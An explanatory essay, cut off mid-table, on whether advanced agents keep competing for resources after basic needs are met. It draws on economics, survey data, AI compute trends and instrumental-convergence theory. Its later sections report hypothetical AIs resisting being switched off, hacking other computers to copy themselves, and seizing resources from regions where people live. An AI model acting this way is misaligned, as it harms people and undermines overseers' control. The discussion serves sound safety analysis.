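# Whether advanced agents still compete for resources once their basic needs are easily met

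## What does it mean to have enough, and what is left to compete for?

People, firms, states and, increasingly, AI systems compete for resources. They do so partly because an agent that lacks something it needs will try to get it from whoever has it. Philosophers, economists and AI safety researchers have asked how much competition would remain if agents could easily get everything they need.

Advanced agents are systems, artificial or not, that plan over long periods and act effectively to reach their goals. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines resources as things that help with a wide variety of goals, such as money, materials and computing power ("compute"). An agent's basic needs are the resources it must have to keep existing and functioning. For an AI, these are mainly power, hardware and permission to run.

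The classic argument that abundance would end competition comes from David Hume's *Of Justice* (1751). Hume imagined a world where everyone, without labour and "without any uncertainty in the event", already has whatever the greediest appetite could want. Nobody there would invent property, because a person who lost something to a neighbour could pick up another just as good. The economist Armen Alchian, in the textbook *Universal Economics* (2018, with William Allen), started from the opposite premise of limited means and "unlimited desires". The two views are compatible because Hume assumed that appetites have a limit and supply exceeds it, while Alchian assumed that they have none. Whether competition would remain therefore depends largely on what "enough" means.

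### Needs and wants

Philosophers disagree about whether needs differ in kind from wants. Brian Barry thought that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", so the importance of a need depends on how much Y matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the examples of Mary, who needs a hat to avoid sunburn, and an arsonist, who needs a match to start a fire. David Wiggins replied that some needs are categorical, such as the need for food and water. Human beings come to harm without them, and he held that avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means in such cases. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, finds Wiggins's account inadequate and proposes a counterfactual test, on which someone needs a thing if the expected quality of their life depends in a certain way on having it.

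Barry's formula suits software best. It is unclear whether a language model has a life that can go well or badly, but anyone can check whether it is running and whether it works, so an AI's basic needs are what it needs *in order to* keep functioning. The line between needs and wants is still blurry. Gillian Brock and David Miller point out in their encyclopedia entry that refrigeration, central heating and internet access began as wants and that many people now count them as needs. Something similar could happen to an AI whose operators replace it whenever a rival does better, because it would need more hardware to stay in service as its rivals got more. For most purposes this matters little, because the agent whose behavior is puzzling is far above any plausible line. It could run on one chip, but it has a thousand and tries to get a thousand more.

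### Satiation and the shape of utility

An agent is satiated in a resource when having more of it would add nothing to what the agent values. A program whose only goal is to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees can use only so much electricity, while a program whose goal is to find ever larger prime numbers can always use more compute.

An agent can lack a point at which it has enough without being greedy. Joseph Raz called a moral principle satiable if it can be met completely, and held that all the principles at the foundation of morality are satiable. Edward (2022) argues that this view is inconsistent with Raz's own approach to saving lives. If even some moral aims have no limit, an agent with impeccable morals could always find a use for more resources.

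Economists use a utility function to describe how much an agent values each amount of a resource. Utility is linear if each further unit is worth as much as the first. Marginal utility diminishes if each further unit is worth less than the one before, though it may always be worth something. Utility is bounded if it can't exceed some ceiling, however much the agent owns. The table gives an example of each shape, plus an agent that is satiated at 5 units. Utilities can be compared only within a row, because different agents' utilities share no common scale.

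| Shape | Utility of *w* units | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *w* | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Diminishing, no ceiling | log₁₀ *w* | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bounded, always rising | 1 − e^(−0.1*w*) | 0.095 | 0.632 | 0.99995 |
| Satiation at 5 | *w* up to 5, then flat | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. The bounded function, 1 − e^(−α*w*), comes from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), in which Thornley and MacAskill recommend it as an ideal to aim for in training AIs. A larger α makes the curve flatten sooner. An agent with this function is never satiated. At 100 units, its utility is within 0.00005 of the ceiling, but it would still prefer 101.

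A bounded agent has no reason to pursue more resources once the next unit isn't worth the trouble. If the effort or risk of getting each further unit lowers its utility by 0.001, it stops when the marginal utility of another unit, α*e*^(−α*w*), falls to 0.001. For α = 0.1, that happens at about 46 units. A linear agent gains 1 per unit, so under the same conditions it never stops. A bounded agent can therefore behave like a satiated one, but only as long as getting more takes some effort or risk.

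The shape of an agent's utility function also determines which gambles it will accept. Forethought gives the example of an AI that prefers $40 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing. With α = 0.01, the sure $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.316. An agent with linear utility would take the gamble, because its expected value is $50. The AI's risk aversion in resources follows from diminishing marginal utility alone.

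Utility can grow without limit even when marginal utility diminishes, and whether it does can matter a lot when the stakes are very large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the riches that AI might bring against the chance of human extinction, using a standard family of utility functions with a parameter θ for risk aversion. Marginal utility falls for every positive θ. At θ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, which has no ceiling. Above 1, utility has a ceiling. For example, at θ = 2 it is 1 − 1/*C*, which stays below 1 however large consumption *C* becomes. Enormous riches are much more likely to outweigh the loss from extinction when θ is 1 or less.

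An agent can have linear utility in resources without valuing them for their own sake. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and can always turn another unit of resources into the same number of paperclips. Its utility is linear in paperclips, so it is also linear in resources.

### Three ways to compete

A resource is rival if one agent's use denies it to others. A chip-hour is rival, and so is a joule. A mathematical proof is not, and neither is a file of model weights, since any number of agents can use copies. (Running the copies takes chip-hours, so a good that is free to share can still create demand for one that isn't.)

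Rivalry is necessary for competition over a resource but doesn't guarantee it. Water is rival because what one person drinks is gone for everyone else, but Hume observed that people leave it in common where it is plentiful. Where water is scarce and land is abundant, they treat water as property but not land.

When agents want more of a rival resource than there is, they need some way to determine who gets it. EconEdLink's *I Don't Want Much, I Just Want More* (2020), a teaching text, lists five common methods: force, first come first served, government decisions, markets and personal characteristics. Three of these are ways for agents to compete directly.

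Agents can compete by bidding in a market, where the winner's payment goes to the seller, so the competition transfers wealth without destroying it. In standard theory, the market is in equilibrium when prices make supply equal demand and nobody has a surplus left over. Satiation can prevent this, because an agent that has enough may leave part of its budget unspent. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (2026) sketches a case with three agents and two goods in which no such prices exist for this reason. A known repair gives the unspent surplus to the other two agents as extra income, a third of a unit each, so that they can afford their shares, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general.

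Agents can also race to claim something first, such as an unowned orbit or a place in a queue for free chips. They all spend resources on being fast, and even the winner doesn't get those resources back. Economists call this kind of competition a contest, in which agents use up resources to raise their chance of winning a prize or their share of it.

The remaining way to get resources is to take them by force or fraud. Attackers and owners both use up resources in a fight, and the fighting may destroy some of what they are fighting over. Fraud can be much harder to notice than theft. If an administrator allocates compute by stated need, an agent that overstates its need gets compute that would have gone to others, without touching anything they already hold. Economists call an allocation rule strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting what it wants.

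These forms of competition can replace one another. Alchian and Allen held that scarcity implies competition of some kind, and that where bidding with money is suppressed, "other forms of competition must occur". If the price of compute were fixed at zero, for instance, agents might queue for it instead of bidding.

### When competition ends

Agents stop competing for a resource when there is enough for every agent to have as much as it wants and each can count on keeping its share.

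Research on dividing a fixed supply among agents defines "enough" precisely as each agent's preferred amount, or "peak". In *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024), an economy has excess demand if the peaks sum to more than the supply, and excess supply if they sum to less. Agents are worse off with more than their peak, and under excess supply an efficient rule gives each of them at least its peak. This model suits things that someone has to take, such as hours of work, but compute is different because its owner can leave it switched off.

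Hume also mentions uncertainty, and Thomas Hobbes had explained a century earlier why it matters. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that even people who don't hope for greater pleasure and would be content with moderate power may pursue more without end, because they "cannot assure the power and means to live well" that they already have without acquiring more. Insecurity therefore raises the amount each agent needs to have enough, and can push total demand past a supply that would otherwise have been ample.

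If ten agents share 100 units of compute and each is satiated at 5 units, they use 50 and leave the other 50 idle. No agent would pay for, race for or steal an idle unit.

If one of the ten agents is insatiable, the other nine still want only 45 units in total, so it can take the remaining 55 without opposition. *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (2023) describes agents who want no more than an equal share as freeing up resources for the rest. An equal share here is 10 units, so each of the nine frees 5, and the tenth gets its own 10 plus those 45.

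No one competes for the surplus, but the other 45 units are at risk because the tenth agent can still use them and may take them unless something protects the other nine agents. An auction would not necessarily protect them, since they can lose their compute without any use of force if they have nothing to bid with.

The danger depends on the shape of the tenth agent's utility function. Suppose it can either keep its 55 units or try to seize everything, ending with 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If its utility is linear, it will try whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 55%. With the bounded function in the table, 55 units already give it almost the maximum utility, so it will try only if it puts that chance above about 99.6%. Both agents always want more, but the bounded one is much less dangerous to the others until it becomes nearly certain of winning.

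The nine may not wait to find out which kind of agent the tenth is. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that some people pursue conquest further than their security requires, and that others who would gladly stay "within modest bounds" cannot survive for long by defence alone. If each of the nine wants 5 extra units to guard the 5 it uses, their total demand rises from 45 units to 90, and the tenth agent's uncontested surplus shrinks from 55 to 10. If each wants 7 extra, they want 108 units when only 100 exist, so one insatiable agent, or only the suspicion of one, can make nine easily satisfied agents compete with each other.

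Two insatiable agents compete even if everyone's basic share is safe. Of 100 units, the other eight agents take 40, and the two each want all of the remaining 60. They could take 30 each, but each would prefer 31, and every unit one gains the other loses. Increasing the supply to 1,000 units wouldn't end the contest, because each would then want all of the remaining 960.

### Four reasons why competition might outlast need

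Hobbes argued that people quarrel for gain, safety and reputation. Advanced agents might compete for four reasons, one of which has nothing to do with motives.

1. An agent's wants may be unlimited, so that no supply is large enough to satisfy it.
2. An agent with limited wants may still seek resources as means to other ends, including the protection of what it has, and the thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals would do so alike.
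3. An agent may care about its relative position, which Keynes set apart from absolute need, and for such positional goods extra supply is no help because two agents cannot both come first.
4. Selection may favour agents that expand, so that they come to make up more of the population even if most agents were easily satisfied at the start.

The four arguments can reinforce one another, but refuting one does not refute the others. An AI that needs only a fixed amount of compute for its goals might still stockpile more as protection against a neighbour it has no reason to trust. Another might have no interest in rank but pursue a goal that more compute would always advance. Even if nearly every agent has limited wants, is secure and doesn't care about status, a few that copy themselves faster than the rest could still end up with most of the hardware.

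## Does cheap production end scarcity?

A good is scarce when agents want more of it than there is, so cheaper production ends scarcity only if demand doesn't grow to match. Most of what researchers know about demand comes from studying people. AI itself has become a useful test of the supply side because its price is falling unusually fast.

### Keynes and the 15-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Barring major wars and large population growth, he thought this could solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only if meeting those needs makes them superior to others. Keynes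 accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth. But he expected people to meet their absolute needs surprisingly soon, and thought a 15-hour week would then satisfy their remaining urge to work.

Keynes counted an absolute need as satisfied once people would rather put their energies into "non-economic purposes", which is a weaker condition than satiation. Someone in that position might gladly accept a second coat as a gift but wouldn't work another day for it. An agent with bounded utility does the same when it stops because the next unit isn't worth the trouble. For a person, the trouble is mostly lost time. A program that never tires and has nothing it would rather do doesn't have that reason to stop, so Keynes's argument could be right about people and still not apply to such a program.

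Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown roughly as Keynes expected, but working hours haven't fallen nearly as far as he predicted. His 15-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. In 2024 the average American worked 1,796 hours and the average German 1,331, according to the OECD figures in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), compiled by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute. JILPT warns against comparing countries' levels because their sources differ, so the trends are more informative. Since 1985, hours have fallen by about 5% in the United States and 20% in Germany. If they kept falling at those rates, Germany would reach Keynes's figure in about 2117 and the United States in about 2720.

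Data over a longer period support Keynes more. Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020) puts annual hours per worker in most early-industrialized countries above 3,000 in 1870. They have since fallen by nearly 60% in Germany and around 40% in Britain, while the decline in the United States has levelled off. Hours per person fell less wherever more women took paid jobs. The economic historian Oisín Gilmore finds that the decline in the manufacturing working week stalled after the 1950s and 1960s and may recently have reversed.

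WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) estimates that people worldwide have taken 35–40% of their new wealth since 1800 as free time. A rough calculation from its figures gives a share in that range. In 1800 the average worker worked 3,200 hours a year and produced €0.70 an hour in today's money, or €2,240 a year. At today's €16 an hour, the same hours would yield €51,200, a gain of €48,960. The average worker now works 2,100 hours, which forgoes €17,600, or 36% of that possible gain.

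The other 64% went into more output, but this doesn't prove people's wants have no limit. Some workers still can't meet their absolute needs, and others might prefer a 15-hour-a-week job but can't find one. WID.world credits unions and labour movements with much of the fall in hours, which suggests that hours depend on bargaining power as well as wants. People may also be working to keep up with each other, which would fit Keynes's idea of relative needs.

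### What economists assume about wanting more

Economists usually avoid the question by assuming non-satiation, which means that a consumer would always prefer some other bundle of goods to the one they have. The standard version, local non-satiation, assumes that a preferred bundle always exists arbitrarily close to the current one.

The assumption implies that consumers spend their whole budget, since otherwise they could buy something slightly better with what was left. It also supports the theorem that when a competitive market is in equilibrium, no other allocation of the same resources can make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

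1. The person who gains must receive a bundle that they couldn't afford, or they would have bought it already.
2. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their whole budget. If it cost less, they could have afforded a slightly better one nearby.
3. The new bundles together therefore cost more than all the budgets combined, which is more than all the existing goods are worth. There aren't enough goods to carry out the proposal.

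Step 2 fails if some agents are satiated. An agent that wants only 5 units of compute but can afford 10 might buy all 10 and leave 5 idle that someone else could have used.

Local non-satiation is a much weaker assumption than "unlimited wants." It allows a consumer to have enough bread or water, as long as they would like more of something else. It also allows utility to be bounded, as long as it keeps rising. In applied work, it only has to hold over what people can afford.

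Introductory textbooks often go further. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain cites several that present unlimited wants as a fact about human nature, including one by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. Bain, a social psychologist, has a stake in the dispute because economics journals have turned down his work on the subject. One editor told him that the number of economists who believe in "literal non-satiation" is "very, very small". Bain calls this dishonest, but economists may simply treat non-satiation as a modelling convenience. Either way, economists chose the premise partly because it helps them prove theorems, and it isn't evidence of what an advanced agent would want.

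### How much do people want?

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people in 42 community samples across six continents to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and then choose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes rose tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The researchers told participants that every prize had the same odds, to stop people from choosing less because they imagined having to work long hours or commit crimes to get the money.

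Someone with unlimited wants should pick the top prize, since it costs nothing extra, but between 8% and 39% of people did so, depending on the country. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Most Americans said they would need at least €95 million, according to *So you want to be very rich?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

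Bain and Bongiorno conclude that unlimited wants aren't universal, and their study design supports this, subject to the usual doubts about hypothetical questions. But a limited want can still be enormous. Ten million dollars for each of eight billion people would equal more than 600 years of the world's current output. The sums are also hard to interpret as demand for goods and services. Ten million dollars buys a lot today partly because most people don't have it and will work for those who do.

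Competition depends more on the insatiable minority than on the majority, since two insatiable agents are enough to sustain it. In a random group of ten people, the chance that at least two would pick the top prize is about 19% if 8% of people would pick it and about 95% if 39% would. In a group of a few hundred, it is close to certain in either case.

The people who chose $100 billion weren't obviously greedier than the others. They were more likely to say they would use the money to help people, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values. If some of them meant it, their wants were unlimited because other people's needs seemed unlimited. An agent with no interest in luxury could reach the same conclusion.

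The economist Richard Easterlin argued that wants grow as fast as incomes, using American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a vacation home or a second car, they wanted and which they had. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed all 11,865 responses. About a third of respondents reported no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want. That is a fair objection to the finding that a third wanted nothing more, but it applies equally to Easterlin's conclusion.

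### Does well-being level off?

Another way to look for satiation is to see whether richer people feel better. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income and then flattens somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported no flattening, even well above $200,000, after prompting 33,391 employed Americans on their phones to rate how they felt.

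Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, to find out why they disagreed. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) split the phone data at an income of $100,000 and compared people at different levels of happiness. Among the least happy 15% or so, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. In the middle it kept rising at about the same rate, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The three researchers traced the 2010 result to its yes-or-no questions, which could separate unhappy people from the rest but couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

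Even the remaining flattening may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three-author paper took the $100,000 threshold from the older study instead of estimating it. Its model also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold, since the two lines didn't have to meet. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a model with flattening did not fit clearly better than a straight line.

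Happiness rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with the same gain in happiness. The gains are small, with median happiness differing by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. If the line continued, another five points would require an income of about $4.2 million. This is diminishing marginal utility with no visible ceiling, but the data are sparse above $200,000, where happiness slowly approaching a ceiling would look much the same. The scale also stops at 100, so it could not show unbounded happiness.

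Reading these results as a utility function has further problems. Killingsworth and colleagues compared different people at one time, so their results don't show how a raise would affect any of them. People may also want money for reasons that aren't reflected in their mood, such as their children's prospects.

The surveys establish that people, who are capable planners, often have limited wants, so intelligence and foresight don't produce insatiability by themselves. But we can't infer much from this evidence about how AIs will turn out. Human wants may be limited because people have one body, a short life and limited waking hours to enjoy things. An AI that can run as many copies as it has chips for lacks those limits. It might have others, depending on what its developers train it to pursue, but surveys of people can't settle whether it will.

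### When cheaper means more

The supply-side case for abundance is that technology keeps making things cheaper. The writer Tomas Pueyo argues that every good is produced from land, raw materials, energy and human work, and that enough intelligence would make all four plentiful. His best example is lighting, an hour of which took five hours of work to buy in 1800 and takes less than a second now.

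The standard reply is the rebound effect, in which people use more of something when it becomes cheaper to use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain's coal consumption had risen greatly as steam engines improved and needed less coal for each job. Cheaper steam power had made many more jobs worth doing.

Whether total resource use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a task becomes *g* times more efficient and its price falls by the same factor. If demand has a constant price elasticity *ε*, the number of tasks rises by a factor of *g*^*ε*, and total resource use changes by a factor of *g*^(*ε*−1). Total use therefore falls if *ε* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The table shows the results for a 13-fold improvement.

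| Elasticity *ε* | Tasks done | Resources used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0.08× |
| 0.5 | 3.6× | 0.28× |
| 1 | 13× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 47× | 3.6× |

A program that only keeps a greenhouse at 20 degrees has an elasticity of zero, because it does the same job at any price. A more efficient heater just saves power. A program that searches for ever larger primes on a fixed budget has an elasticity of 1, because it spends the whole budget on computing whatever the price. Elasticity rises above 1 only when a lower price increases total spending, with the extra money coming from new users or from other spending.

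The rebound can be smaller than the saving, as home lighting shows. A household that bought one hour of Pueyo's light each week in 1800 would now have to keep more than 100 lamps on day and night to spend as much labour on light, which hardly anyone wants to do. The rebound also tends to be weak when the cheaper input is a small part of the total cost. If electricity makes up 5% of the cost of a service, halving the power it needs lowers the price by only 2.5%, which will attract few extra customers. Governments can also prevent a rebound by capping total use or taxing away the saving.

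### AI gets cheaper and compute stays scarce

AI is a hard case for the view that falling prices end scarcity. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this cost has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

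The rate of decline depends on what is measured. It is 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. For any given score, it slows over time, from about 75-fold a year at first to under 5-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. In comments on Roodman and Bye's article, one reader asked how much of the decline came from investors subsidizing customers. Another doubted that the full cost of finished work, including retries and human checking, was falling nearly as fast.

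Even a much slower decline would make the basic needs of a fixed AI system very cheap to meet. If an AI only had to answer science questions as well as o3 did to stay in service, the cost of running it would have fallen several hundredfold in a year and a half.

Spending on compute has still risen. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

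If the 13-fold price fall alone had caused the fourfold growth in Anthropic's spending, the elasticity of demand would be about 1.5. The true figure is probably lower, because much of the money goes on training new models and customers would have paid for better models even if prices had not fallen. In CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, Benjamin Dichter attributes the extra spending to the Jevons effect, but these totals are not enough to separate the effect of lower prices from that of better models.

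The industry's supply of chips and data centres grows more slowly than its spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year. Chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, but training costs still rise 3.5-fold. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, as much as about a million American homes. A data centre that size takes about two years to build, and in that time a company whose spending quadruples every year would increase it about 16-fold.

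Meeting an AI's needs at a fixed level of ability is getting cheaper, yet companies are competing harder than ever for chips and power. Most of that competition is to run the newest and most capable models, which are continually replaced by better ones. If customers were content with what o3 could do, today's chips would probably be more than enough. But this is competition between companies, and their demand doesn't show what an AI would want for itself.

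### How far can supply grow?

The energy needed for computing can't fall without limit, at least for computers that work as present ones do. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. Erasing sets a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, so two possible states become one. The laws of physics don't let two microscopic states merge, so the difference between them has to leave the cell as heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

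Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum. Nvidia's H100 draws about 700 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so each operation uses about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. If efficiency doubled every two years, that gap would close in about 56 years. The actual gap is smaller, because each operation on ordinary hardware erases many bits.

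Cooling a computer lowers the limit. At 3 kelvin, near the temperature of deep space, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid erasing anything by undoing its intermediate steps once it has the answer. But undoing steps takes time and memory, and correcting errors still means erasing bits. Once engineers have made computers as efficient as they can, an agent that wants more computing will need more energy.

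Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If energy use starts at a level *D* and grows at a rate *r* each year, it reaches a supply *S* after ln(*S*/*D*) / ln(1 + *r*) years.

| Energy source | Watts | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 460 | 95 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1,540 | 320 |
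| 10²⁰ stars like the Sun | 3.8 × 10⁴⁶ | 3,870 | 800 |

The last row uses the top of Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilization starting from Earth could eventually reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. He estimated that these stars could support around 10³⁵ lives as biological humans or 10⁵⁸ as digital minds. Both estimates depend on many assumptions about future technology. The number of reachable stars is finite because the expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies away too fast for any ship to catch.

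The last row is also far too generous, even if every star were as bright as the Sun (most are dimmer). The stars are spread across billions of light-years, so nobody could use them all within 4,000 years. Suppose settlers expand in every direction at a constant speed through evenly scattered stars. The volume they have reached grows with the cube of *t*, the number of years since they left, so their supply grows by 3/*t* a year. That is 2% a year after 150 years and 0.2% after 1,500. Demand that keeps growing at 2% a year will eventually exceed supply, however fast they travel.

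Exponential growth in energy use soon uses up even huge additions to supply. A second Sun would postpone the limit by 35 years if use grew 2% a year, and by about seven years if it grew 10%.

If agents' demand doesn't grow, the Sun's output is close to unlimited. Ten billion agents that each wanted a megawatt would use 10¹⁶ watts, which is 500 times what humanity uses today but less than a thirty-billionth of the Sun's output. They would have no reason to compete for energy as long as the Sun lasted and each could count on its share. If their total demand grew by 2% a year, whether because each wanted more or because there were more of them, they would reach the Sun's full output in about 1,230 years. Even an agent that only ever wants a megawatt has a reason to save up stars for later if it wants that megawatt forever, because the total fuel it needs has no limit.

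A shortage that is more than a thousand years away can still cause competition now. If early claims to stars or orbits are likely to last, an agent that expects to want them eventually has a reason to take them before its rivals do. The more the agent cares about the distant future, the stronger that reason is. A person might care very little about who owns a particular star in the year 3500, but an AI whose utility is linear in resources, and who has no preference for sooner over later, would count losing that star then as heavily as losing it today.

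## Does the theory of instrumental goals imply a drive for resources without limit?

Agents may seek resources as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps them achieve another goal. Nearly everything an agent might do takes matter, energy or computing, so two agents with different final goals could still want the same chips. If more resources are always useful, agents might never stop collecting them, even if they don't value resources for their own sake.

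### The chess robot and the digits of pi

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described several "drives" that he expected in any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system, including drives to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. His opening example, which Clark quotes in a recent defence of this argument, *The Veto Variable* (2026), is a robot built to play chess. Omohundro expected it to resist being switched off, hack other computers to copy itself, and gather resources whatever the danger to anyone else. He defined the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he didn't think they were inevitable.

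In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, now known as instrumental convergence. Some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and Bostrom inferred that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Even an AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would then have a reason, in many situations, to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources".

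The case for an unlimited drive assumes that expansion would use few of an agent's existing resources. Bostrom thought that an agent could always find some use for more, such as building faster computers, backups or stronger defences, though each addition might help less than the one before. But once it could build probes that copy themselves, reaching another star would use almost none of its resources, so even a tiny benefit would be worth having. He made exceptions for agents that lack such technology and for agents with rivals of similar power.

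### Free options can't hurt

The mathematics behind the thesis is simple. Suppose an agent can carry out any plan in a set *A*, and extra resources enlarge the set to *B* without removing anything. Whatever the agent's utility function *u*, the best plan in *B* is at least as good as the best plan in *A*, because the old favourite is still available:

max *u* over *B* ≥ max *u* over *A*, whenever *B* contains *A*.

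An AI with 100 chips can do whatever it could do with ten by leaving 90 switched off.

This holds for every goal, but only if getting, keeping and choosing among the extra options has no drawbacks. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives several ways this condition might fail. More options take longer to consider, and having more than others do may cause resentment. If an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would just delay the delivery.

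The inequality also allows for a tie. A satiated agent gains nothing from the larger set, so has no reason to prefer that set. The result is not specific to resources, since it applies equally to what Gallow calls "cost-free birthday candles", which nobody expects AIs to hoard.

### Taking from a place the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that has to acquire its resources. The agent's universe consists of separate regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its actions may use up resources or yield new ones, and the resources it has determine what it can do next. The agent scores each region's final state and always follows a strategy that maximizes the sum of these scores.

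Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent often won't leave a region alone, even if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there.

1. Changing the region costs the agent nothing in score, because the region's score is constant.
2. Some projects there may pay for themselves, as solar panels eventually return the energy it took to build them. If the agent can run such a project with resources it would otherwise leave idle, at least one of its best strategies includes taking resources from the region.
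3. If those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, *every* best strategy includes taking some.
4. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little. Let Δ be the most that the region's state can add to or subtract from the total. The agent still takes resources if they improve the result elsewhere by more than Δ.

For example, suppose people live in the region and their fate can change the agent's score by at most 10 points. If the agent can score 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 115 with them, it will take the resources. If the resources would raise its score elsewhere only to 108, the theorem doesn't determine whether it will take them.

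Their "Bit Universe" shows how much an agent has reason to take. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn any intact bit, which ruins that bit for good and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Say the region it cares about reads 000 and a region it doesn't care about reads 101. The agent burns all three bits of the second region and ends up with 111 in the first. But if the first region had started as 110, burning one bit would have been enough, and the agent would have had no reason either to burn or to spare the other two.

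So in the model, the agent is driven to acquire as many resources as it can use. That amount is unlimited only if its goal is unlimited, or if the agent can always find another use for resources in pursuing a limited goal.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares developed the model partly to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave people alone. They replied that abundance elsewhere isn't enough to protect people, because an agent can take resources both there and here. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in living matter. An indifferent agent would leave this energy alone only if taking it used more resources than it yielded.

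But even a tiny risk could be enough to deter an agent from taking more. An agent that already had the rest of the Sun's output would increase its energy by only about one part in 2.2 billion if it also took the sunlight that reaches Earth. If its utility were linear in energy, it wouldn't try if the attempt carried more than a one-in-2.2-billion chance of losing everything. The model leaves out such risks because its agent knows exactly what every action will lead to. It also treats other agents only as part of the environment, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge as a limitation. Leaving people alone might also be risky if they could switch the agent off, but then the agent would be taking the sunlight for security, not because it had a use for it.

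### What "most goals" means

The best-known theorem in this field is about keeping options available rather than acquiring resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In this standard model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They proved that in many such environments, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep a range of options available.

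For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and then settle permanently in state B or state C. It cares only about its average reward over the long run, so only the state it ends in matters. The three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which state has which reward, so there are six possible assignments.

| Reward for being off | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best first move |
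|---|---|---|---|
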